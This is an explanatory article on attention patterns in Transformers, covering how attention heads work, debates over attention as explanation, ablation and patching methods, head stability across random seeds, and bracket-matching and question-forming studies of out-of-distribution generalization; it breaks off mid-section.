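# Attention patterns in Transformers: predicting behaviour and explaining it

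## What is an attention pattern, and what can be learned from one?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention pattern is the table of weights showing how much a head, at each token, draws on every other token. These tables take little computation to produce and many are easy to read, so people who study the insides of trained models often look at them.

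It is less clear what we can infer about a model from such a table. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 79 small Transformers that turn English statements into questions. One attention pattern, visible on ordinary sentences, helped predict which grammatical rule a model would follow on an unfamiliar kind of sentence. But when the researchers flattened that pattern, the models' answers barely changed.

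### Inside one attention head

At every layer, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be relevant to the current token, the key describes what information a token can provide, and the value is the content the head would move from that token to the current one.

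The head then compares the current token's query with the key of every token it has access to. In a model that reads left to right, that means the current token and those before it. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For current token i and source token j:

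aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The weights aᵢⱼ make up the attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix (the output matrix), and adds the result to the current token's vector, where later layers can use it.

As an example, a model reads the four tokens "Aunt Sally met Aunt" and has to predict the next one. The current token is the second "Aunt". The numbers are invented, and d = 4.

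| Source token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| Sally | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (0, 2) |
| met | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (3, 1) |
| Aunt | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is about (0.3, 1.6), and nearly all of the second number comes from "Sally". If the output matrix turns that second number into a higher score for "Sally" as the next word, the head helps the model write "Aunt Sally met Aunt Sally".

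The weight column is one row of the attention pattern, and its shape is typical of an induction head, a long-studied type of head that draws on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Two other shapes are at least as well known. In a previous-token head, each token draws mainly on the one just before it. Many heads also put most of their weight, at most positions, on the first token of the text.

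### What the pattern leaves open

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attention head's choice of which tokens to read from is completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes it. Queries and keys determine the attention pattern. The pattern doesn't show what the head reads or how it writes it, because those depend on the values and the output matrix.

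If the value of "Sally" in the example shrinks from (0, 2) to (0, 0.1) and nothing else changes, "Sally" still has 76% of the weight. But it contributes a vector of length 0.08, while "met", with 4% of the weight, contributes one of length 0.12. For this reason *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

Large models routinely behave this way. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention on a standard set of web text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of almost 80% for a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model. The first token is usually just a marker for the start of the text, so equating weight with importance would make that marker the most important word in almost any document. The 2025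 paper also examines one head in the model Gemma 7B, which attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker's value vector is the smallest of all, so the head moves very little information when it attends there.

The two papers disagree, however, about the pattern's function. Barbero and colleagues argue that resting heads keep a deep model from blending its tokens together. They changed one word of a text and found that the disturbance spread much further through Gemma 7B when the start marker was missing. *From Attention to Activation* treats the same pattern as a symptom of an architectural flaw that a good model could do without. Looking at the pattern did not settle its function, even though it is about the most common one in language models.

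The table also doesn't show the sign of a head's effect. Negating the output matrix in the example would make the head lower the probability of "Sally" without changing the attention weights. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes heads that consistently lower a model's performance on a task, so that disrupting them improves it.

By the middle layers, a token's vector holds much information that earlier heads have written there, so the word itself may be a poor guide to what the vector contains. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", attended to an unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related information onto that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight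 on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond to a country that does not fit its context, which would be hard to guess from the words it linked.

A head's attention pattern also doesn't show how later layers use the head's output. A previous-token head's pattern looks uninteresting on its own, but in the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, an induction head in the next layer needs that head's output to find the right token.

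An attention pattern also doesn't show why the model attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that broke off after a second "Aunt". The model attended to "Sally" and completed the text with "Sally". They argue that the attention alone doesn't usefully explain the completion, because it leaves open why the model attended to that word and not another. They concluded that the relevant heads combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the keys, the model fell back on generic aunt names.

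### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and many models

An attention pattern that holds on every example checked may still fail on others. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two pieces the model splits a year into, such as "1" and "776". All their evidence suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

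In-distribution (ID) inputs are of the kind the model trained on, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from them systematically. In the question task of Li and colleagues, an ID sentence is "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". To form the question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Here both are the same "does", so a model can score perfectly in training with either rule. The two rules give different questions for an OOD sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary yields "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one yields "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?". A model's generalization rule is the rule that describes its answers on OOD inputs.

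Models with the same design and training data can learn different generalization rules. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. The 79 question-forming models differ essentially only in their seeds. They form a model population, a set of separately trained models that researchers compare with one another. Researchers can count how often models in the population that have a pattern also follow a rule, whereas a single model gives them only one case of the two occurring together.

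A common way to score such a forecast is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose we score five models by how strongly some head in each attends to the main auxiliary. The two models that follow the main-clause rule score 0.6 and 0.3, and the other three score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The follower has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a follower and a non-follower, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC needs no cut-off between high and low scores, but it does not measure what would happen if someone altered the attention.

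### Interfering with a head

To learn how a component affects a model's output, researchers change something inside the model while it runs. In ablation, they remove or flatten the component's contribution and measure how the output changes. Ablation can be done in several ways, which test different things.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. It is the simplest method, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If a head adds roughly the same vector to every text and later layers depend on that vector, zeroing the head would damage the model even if the head's attention pattern were irrelevant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeros are typically out-of-distribution for the network, meaning that later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

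Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. This removes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage, because experimenters usually want to test one specific task and leave general language processing intact.

Both methods, in this form, act on everything the head writes. To test the pattern alone, Li and colleagues changed only the attention weights and left the values and the output matrix in place. In uniform-attention ablation, the head attends equally to every token it has access to; in their version of mean ablation, it uses its average pattern. With uniform weights of 0.25, the head in the "Aunt Sally" example produces (1.25, 0.75) instead of (0.3, 1.6). The new vector is about the same length but no longer singles out "Sally". A model with uniform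 attention can still do its task by an orderly method. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer Transformer can process nested brackets correctly with uniform attention.

Activation patching is more selective. An activation is any intermediate result in the model's computation, and patching copies one from a run on one text into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching only tests for information that differs between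 the two prompts, so a source prompt in Italian about the Colosseum would instead pick out components that track the language of the text.

The direction of the copy also matters. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The results can differ when either of two heads can supply the answer alone, because then neither is necessary and a test for necessity will miss both. This happens in real models, where a later head sometimes takes over when an earlier one fails. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the takeover is usually partial. They cite a case in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter would see only the other 30%.

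### Predicting, changing and explaining

"X predicts Y", "changing X changes Y" and "X is part of how Y comes about" are three separate claims that are easy to confuse. For example, a falling barometer on a ship predicts a storm some hours later. But fixing the needle in place would not change the weather, and the needle plays no part in how storms form. The reading is a reliable predictor because falling air pressure both moves the needle and is part of how storms form.

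Now suppose the captain takes in the sails whenever the barometer falls. The reading is only a symptom of the storm, but it causes the sails to come down, so they would stay up if someone held the needle still. If a mate also watches the sky and gives the order when the captain does not, holding the needle still no longer makes a difference, even though the captain does act on the barometer when nobody touches it. Conversely, a false cry of "storm!" would bring the sails in on any day, but that does not mean shouting played a part in bringing them in last night.

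A high AUROC across a model population supports the first claim by establishing a predictive regularity, an association that lets one quantity be used to forecast another, whatever causes it. Ablation and patching test the second claim for a specific change to a specific component on a given set of inputs. The third claim is about mechanism, meaning the parts of a model and their interactions that causally produce a given behaviour. Supporting it for an attention head requires knowing where the head attends, what it reads and writes, and which later parts of the model use the result. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what causally produces the model's output. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a good forecast already counts as understanding.

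The first claim holds for the question-forming models, since their attention patterns on familiar sentences predict which rule they follow on unfamiliar ones. The second claim fails, at least for the two ways in which Li and colleagues altered the pattern. This makes the third claim less likely but doesn't rule it out, because altering the pattern would also have no effect if another part of the network compensated for the change.

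## Do models that solve the same task develop the same attention patterns?

Attention patterns can serve as predictors across a population of models only if they recur from one model to the next. Some of the simplest do. Previous-token heads, for example, form in many models at about the same point in training. But many other heads differ when the same network is retrained from a new random seed. Work on a small bracket-matching task helps explain why, since a network can solve that task with very different attention patterns, including one that attends equally to every token.

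### Sorting the heads of BERT

In 2019 several groups catalogued the attention heads of BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in masked words, and its heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a version with 12 layers of 12 heads and recorded where each head attended.

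Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word received more than about 10%, so their output was roughly an average of the whole passage. The separator, a token that marks the end of a stretch of text, was the most common target and received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were even, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would receive about 1/64.

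Clark and colleagues suspected that heads in BERT attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes to the attention on the separator had little effect on BERT's output. Heads in later language models attend to the start marker in a similar way.

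They tested heads for grammar by treating the word each head attended to most as its prediction. One head picked the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, whereas the best rule of the form "always choose the word n places away" managed 40.0%. Another matched articles and similar words to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7% for the best such rule. Some heads that seemed to track grammar did little better than a fixed-distance rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule "choose the next word" scored 70.2%. No head was good at grammar in general. The best one got 34.5% of all relations right, against 26.3% for that rule.

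Clark and colleagues also measured how differently each pair of heads attended, and plotted the heads so that similar ones were close together. The heads formed clear clusters, many of which matched the types already described, and heads from the same layer tended to be near each other.

Cataloguing the attention patterns in one network doesn't show whether another network would develop the same ones. Clark and colleagues found similar attention to separators in a second version of BERT and took this as a sign that the pattern has a systematic cause. But this evidence covers only one more model and one very common pattern.

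It was also unclear whether the heads with interpretable patterns were the ones that mattered. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019 that seem to disagree. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT and found that, for most tasks, the head in each layer that hurt performance most when disabled tended not to have an interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues trained translation models further with a penalty on the number of active heads. Most of the heads that stayed active had a recognisable role, such as attending to a fixed position, to words in a particular grammatical relation, or to rare words.

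Wen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different kinds of importance. Disabling a head while everything else stays fixed shows how much the current network relies on it. Training under a penalty lets the other heads adapt, so it shows which heads a network keeps when it has to use fewer. However, the remaining heads may change during this training, in which case we can infer little from their roles about the heads in the original model.

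### The dispute over attention as explanation

Other researchers asked more narrowly whether a high attention weight on a word explains a model's answer. The main experiments used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. A single attention layer near the end of these models weights the words before the model classifies the text. The results therefore don't carry over directly to a Transformer, which has many attention heads in many layers.

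Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes two of its tests. The first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed, and found only weak correlations. In the second, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained model's attention weights. They shuffled the weights, then searched for a set as different as possible from the original that left the output nearly the same, and often found one. They argued that the actual weights can't faithfully explain an output if very different weights would have produced the same one.

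Serrano and Smith (2019) tested how well attention weights rank tokens by importance. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they removed tokens in ranked order and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Rankings that combined a token's attention weight with its gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight) predicted importance better than rankings based on the weights alone.

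Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement test. Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a model computes them using parts trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. The existence of alternatives is also unsurprising, since a 179-word film review has 179 weights that all feed into a single yes-or-no score.

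They ran four tests of their own. In one, they trained LSTMs with equal weights on every word to find out whether the tasks needed attention. On two news-sorting tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They concluded that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both tasks.

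They then trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. The models' attention was surprisingly similar for short sentences from film reviews. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, it differed so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention patterns looked less remarkable.

In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether another model can use the information in the attention weights. They built a simple network that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed weights for combining the words. For comparison, they also trained an adversary, a complete LSTM, to reproduce the original model's outputs while keeping its attention as far from the original as possible. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with each set of weights.

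| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better on all four tasks with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked much less well on every task except anemia, where a few telltale words decide most positive cases.

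Yet the adversaries performed well. On full film reviews, one reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention differed by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM only to match the original's outputs, the difference in attention was between 0.04 and 0.10 on the four tasks. So ordinary training on these tasks tended to produce similar attention, but models with quite different attention could perform equally well.

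The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial models give reason to doubt that attention is the one faithful account of a decision, but they held that it can still offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person. Clark and colleagues avoided the dispute by studying what a model had learned. A head that tracks a grammatical relation is evidence of that learning even if the model doesn't always use the head for a given task.

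*Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make attention a more faithful explanation of a model's predictions, for example by training it to be sparse. It also cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who asked why anyone needs attention for this purpose when other measures of word importance exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that Jain and Wallace and their critics relied mainly on experiments, which leaves open how much attention patterns can differ in principle between networks that solve the same task.

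### Retraining the same Transformer

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a small check on LSTMs, using eight seeds. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did the same for Transformers on a much larger scale. They trained 26 architectures of 2 to 12 layers on ordinary text, counting a change of training method as a new architecture. They trained the 24 smaller ones 50 times each and the two 12-layer ones, which are the size of GPT-2 small, 5 times each. Runs of the same architecture differed only in their random seed.

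Comparing heads across these models takes some care, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 3 in one model may correspond to head 7 in another. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by their attention patterns:

1. They chose one model as the anchor and ran it and the other models on the same 100 short texts.
2. For a head h in the anchor and a head h′ in the same layer of another model, they wrote out both attention tables as long lists of numbers and computed the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token from the same position.
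3. They averaged this similarity over the 100 texts and kept the best match for h in the other model.
4. They averaged the best matches over all the other models.

With N models, and s̄ₙ(h, h′) for the average similarity between h and head h′ of model n, the stability of head h is:

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxₕ′ s̄ₙ(h, h′)

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The least stable layer was generally near the middle in the 8- and 12-layer architectures, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Letting a head match any head in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the dip is mostly not caused by the same heads appearing in earlier or later layers.

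A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret on its own. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can score well above zero. For example, if one head always attends to the first token and another attends equally to every token so far, their cosine similarity on a text of n tokens is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty. Bali and colleagues report that stability drops sharply as texts get longer, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop could instead come from this effect of length on cosine similarity, but that would not explain the dip in the middle layers, since all layers process the same texts.

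The middle layers also contained the most distinctive heads, meaning those least like the others in their layer. This may contribute to the dip. If a layer has several near-copies of a head, a good match is easy to find, and the procedure allows two heads in the anchor to share one match. A head without near-copies gets a high score only if the other model has developed that particular head too.

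The training method had a large effect on how stable heads were. Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard optimiser, with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the network's weights a little at each step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all attention-only models, but only slightly more stable in shallow models with the usual architecture. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed, so two training methods can produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

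Bali and colleagues suspect that growing weights cause the instability. Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable, but the correlation varied from −0.96 to −0.03 across architectures with at least four layers.

Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter by zeroing one head at a time in the anchor model and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. The deeper the layer, the more important its unstable heads were compared with its stable ones. If this holds up, the heads that contribute most in later layers are also the hardest to find again in another model. The evidence is thin, because each layer's correlation rests on only 8 to 16 heads, and they call the correlations small and somewhat noisy. Zeroing a head can also do damage unrelated to its attention pattern.

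The vectors that pass from layer to layer were more alike across models than the heads that write to them. Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the vectors and the heads, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable. Still, the result fits the idea that models trained from different random seeds arrive at similar information through different heads.

### Regular in time, irregular in place

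Previous-token heads are a good test of how consistently a head type can develop across models, because they are simple and probably useful to any language model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked them through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from many stages of training. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. It scored each head by the average attention weight that each token gives to the one just before it.

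Models of every size developed strong previous-token attention after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve based only on training time accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest previous-token score across all models and snapshots. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and reached higher peak scores.

The location of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little consistency between sizes. A researcher who found a previous-token head in layer 3 of one model could reasonably expect the next model to have one, but not in the same layer. Bali and colleagues searched across all layers, which was a useful check because the head would have looked unstable if they had compared two such models within layers only.

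Trott argues that "the same head" can mean several things. Two heads may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Heads that match in one of these ways may not match in the others. Trott measured only attention, so the study shows that heads with this pattern appear on a common schedule, but not whether they do the same job in each model.

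### A task that many patterns can solve

It is hard to say which attention patterns a natural-language task requires, so Wen and colleagues chose a task with known rules. The input is a string of brackets of several types, correctly nested up to some maximum depth, and the model must predict the next bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner appears. The top of the stack is then the next bracket to close. The equivalent attention pattern would put most of the weight on the most recent unclosed bracket. Earlier studies had found attention heads with this pattern and had shown mathematically how a Transformer could use them. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model needs such heads to do the task well.

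#### The balance condition

They analysed two-layer Transformers and assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. The second layer then has to determine which bracket is still open.

Suppose the model has just read a closing bracket q, and at least one bracket is still open. An opening bracket o and its matching closing bracket c appear earlier in the string. Let s(o, q) be the query-key score between q and o, and let v(o) be the value vector of o after the network subtracts the mean of its entries. The head adds up the value vectors of all tokens, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. The usual division by the sum of the exponentials makes no difference here, because in this design the network immediately rescales the result to a fixed length.

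A completed pair has no bearing on which bracket must close next. So its two contributions should cancel:

exp(s(o, q)) · v(o) + exp(s(c, q)) · v(c) = 0

This requires v(o) and v(c) to point in opposite directions, with lengths that make up for any difference in attention. Taking lengths and logarithms gives:

s(o, q) − s(c, q) = ln(|v(c)| / |v(o)|)

The right-hand side does not depend on q, so the left-hand side must be the same wherever the model makes its prediction. This is the balance condition. For every matching pair and any two such closing brackets q₁ and q₂:

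s(o, q₁) − s(c, q₁) = s(o, q₂) − s(c, q₂)

Under this condition, the model may attend more to an opening bracket than to its partner, or less, as long as the ratio between the two attention weights stays constant. For example, the pair cancels with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 if the values are (1, 0) and (−3, 0), and with equal weights if the values are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The condition does not determine how attention is divided between different pairs, or require the bracket that is still open to get more than the rest.

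#### Why a good model must satisfy it

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a result about formal languages. By this lemma, any long enough string in certain languages contains a stretch that can repeat any number of times, and the string will still belong to the language. In this proof, the stretch is a completed pair of brackets.

Two strings need different answers if the last bracket still open is "(" in one and "[" in the other. Inserting copies of the same completed pair into both strings doesn't change either correct answer. But if the pair's contributions don't cancel exactly, each copy adds the same leftover vector to both sums, and after enough copies the leftover outweighs everything else.

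As an invented example, suppose the sums for the two strings start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle, and each pair adds a leftover of (0.1, 0.1). After 10 pairs the sums are (2, 1) and (1, 2), about 37 degrees apart. After 1,000 pairs they are (101, 100) and (100, 101), less than one degree apart. The network rescales each sum to the same length, so only the direction affects its predictions, which become practically identical for the two strings. At least one prediction must then be wrong. A model that predicts optimally at every length therefore can't have any leftover, provided that every bracket's value vector is non-zero after the subtraction.

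Real models train on strings of limited length, so Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a model is close enough to optimal on strings of length N, the leftover from one pair, relative to the part of the sum that separates different answers, is at most a constant divided by N. Pairs must therefore cancel more exactly in a model that handles longer strings well.

#### Why uniform attention is enough

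Wen and colleagues also proved a converse, that a model with balanced attention can predict perfectly if it has suitable value vectors and a suitable feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Completed pairs cancel in the weighted sum of value vectors, leaving only the brackets still open. Each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction in that sum, so the feed-forward network can identify the bracket that must close next.

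Uniform attention is the simplest way to satisfy the balance condition, because all scores are zero and so are the differences between them. For example, the three brackets in the string "( [ ]" could have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With a weight of one third each, they sum to (0.33, 0). The square brackets cancel and the open "(" remains, so the next closing bracket must be ")".

The first layer can find the depth with uniform attention too. It counts +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, and compares the total with a constant from the start marker. Without a start marker the method would fail, because uniform attention takes an average, which is the same for a string and for that string written twice. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed at uniform, and these predicted the brackets with more than 99% accuracy. All the information about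 nesting was in the values and the feed-forward networks, which an attention table doesn't show.

### What training finds in practice

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training favours the stack-like pattern even though many other solutions provably exist. They trained small two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on strings of this kind, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

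Wen and colleagues then compared models from 40 random initialisations. The attention variation between two models is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of their attention tables. On one test string, it averaged 2.20 for models that received information about each bracket's position and 2.27 for models that did not. Random attention tables differed by 2.85 on average. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the variation fell to 0.24.

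The random figure is a reference point that differences between models can exceed. In a further experiment with slightly different models and 40 other strings, the second layers of the two-layer models differed by 7.0 to 9.3 on average, while random tables differed by 3.33. Random tables spread attention fairly widely, whereas two heads that each focus sharply on different tokens can disagree much more. The first layers in that experiment differed by less than 0.2. Bali and colleagues also found near-perfect agreement in the first layer of a language model, so early layers may be a better place to look for recurring patterns.

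Different seeds led to much the same attention when the first layer was fixed in one particular way, as the low figure of 0.24 shows, so variation is not inevitable. Other ways of representing type and depth, or another learning rate, still led to different patterns. Wen and colleagues suggest that strong constraints on a model can steer training towards one solution. If so, results on stability would depend a good deal on design choices.

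The models were highly accurate on short strings but far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned the rule in general. Wen and colleagues measured each model's balance violation, which is how much a completed pair leaves behind in the sum on average, relative to the part of the sum that separates different answers. Among models with the fixed first layer, those with larger violations did worse on the long strings. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing an answer when completed pairs are added to the start of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

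Balance violation, measured inside the model, helped to predict its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, and a proof explained the connection. But balance violation depends on the value vectors as well as the attention scores, so it is not an attention pattern, and two models with the same attention table can have very different violations. The correlation also disappeared when Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings that could stop before all brackets had closed, although the training penalty still helped.

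### What a missing or shared pattern can tell us

The uniform-attention models keep track of nesting almost perfectly without a stack-like head. A missing head type therefore rules out a computation only if there is independent reason to think that the model has no other way to perform it.

Models with the same attention pattern can also compute different things. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy a string of brackets, and it reached over 90% accuracy. Its attention head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The model could copy without attention because each token's vector also reaches the output directly, bypassing the head. A model that used closing brackets to track nesting could have the same attention pattern.

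Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads in the Pythia language models that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "the marinated lamb" and "the friendly lamb". In the smallest model, one head directed an average of 76% of the ambiguous word's attention to the clue word ("marinated" or "friendly" in these examples). But the clue always came directly before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern.

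To separate the two, Rivière and Trott put a phrase such as "kind of" between the clue and the ambiguous word, and tried clues from other word classes. After these changes, the heads in the smallest model attended to the clue less reliably, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to it. Yet ablating the candidate heads impaired disambiguation especially in the smallest model. Apparently a head that depends heavily on word position can still help a model distinguish two meanings.

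The bracket theorem gives these conclusions limited support because it covers only two-layer Transformers whose first layer passes on just the type and depth of each bracket. Wen and colleagues argue that larger and less restricted models can only have more solutions, since extra layers can pass their input along. This argument extends the claim that many solutions exist, but it doesn't show how often training finds them in a large language model.

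The theorem also depends on a detail of the design. A standard GPT layer adds the token's own vector before rescaling the sum. With this design, a similar balance condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient for perfect prediction at every length, because the attention layer's contribution shrinks towards zero as the string grows. The theorem doesn't rule out interpretable heads, which clearly form in BERT and Pythia.

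Forecasting behaviour from attention heads requires some variation between models. If all 79 question-forming models had developed the same heads, those heads could not have helped predict which rule each model would follow. A useful predictor must vary with the behaviour but stay similar enough across models for researchers to recognise it. Hierarchical heads, whose attention separates tokens that break correct nesting from those that do not, are a candidate.

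## Can attention on familiar inputs show which rule a model has learned?

Li and colleagues looked for hierarchical heads in 270 small Transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules give the same answers on the training strings, so accuracy on familiar strings can't show which rule a model has learned. Li and colleagues asked whether attention on those strings can. Parts of the work first appeared in two workshop papers. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that attention patterns could predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) described how the models differ and released the models' weights. The current version adds the 79 question-forming models.

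### Training data that fit two rules

The design goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument about how children learn to form questions. He said that children rarely hear sentences that show whether to move the first auxiliary or the main one, but that they all learn to move the main one. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, put neural networks, mostly LSTMs and related types, in a similar position. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. They then tested the networks on statements such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first word of the question shows which auxiliary the network moved. Which rule a network preferred depended on the random seed and on design details with no obvious connection to grammar. In one design, the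 share of questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds.

Behaviour on ordinary text can be just as poor a guide to which rule a model has learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made 100 versions of BERT by training the same starting model further to judge whether one sentence implies another. On sentences like those in training, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, so a model's ordinary test score would have been almost useless for predicting how well it did on them.

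### Two rules for brackets

The strings of Li and colleagues contain only one type of bracket. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j tokens and c(j) the number of closing ones. The difference o(j) − c(j) is the depth at token j. For a string of n brackets, the two rules are:

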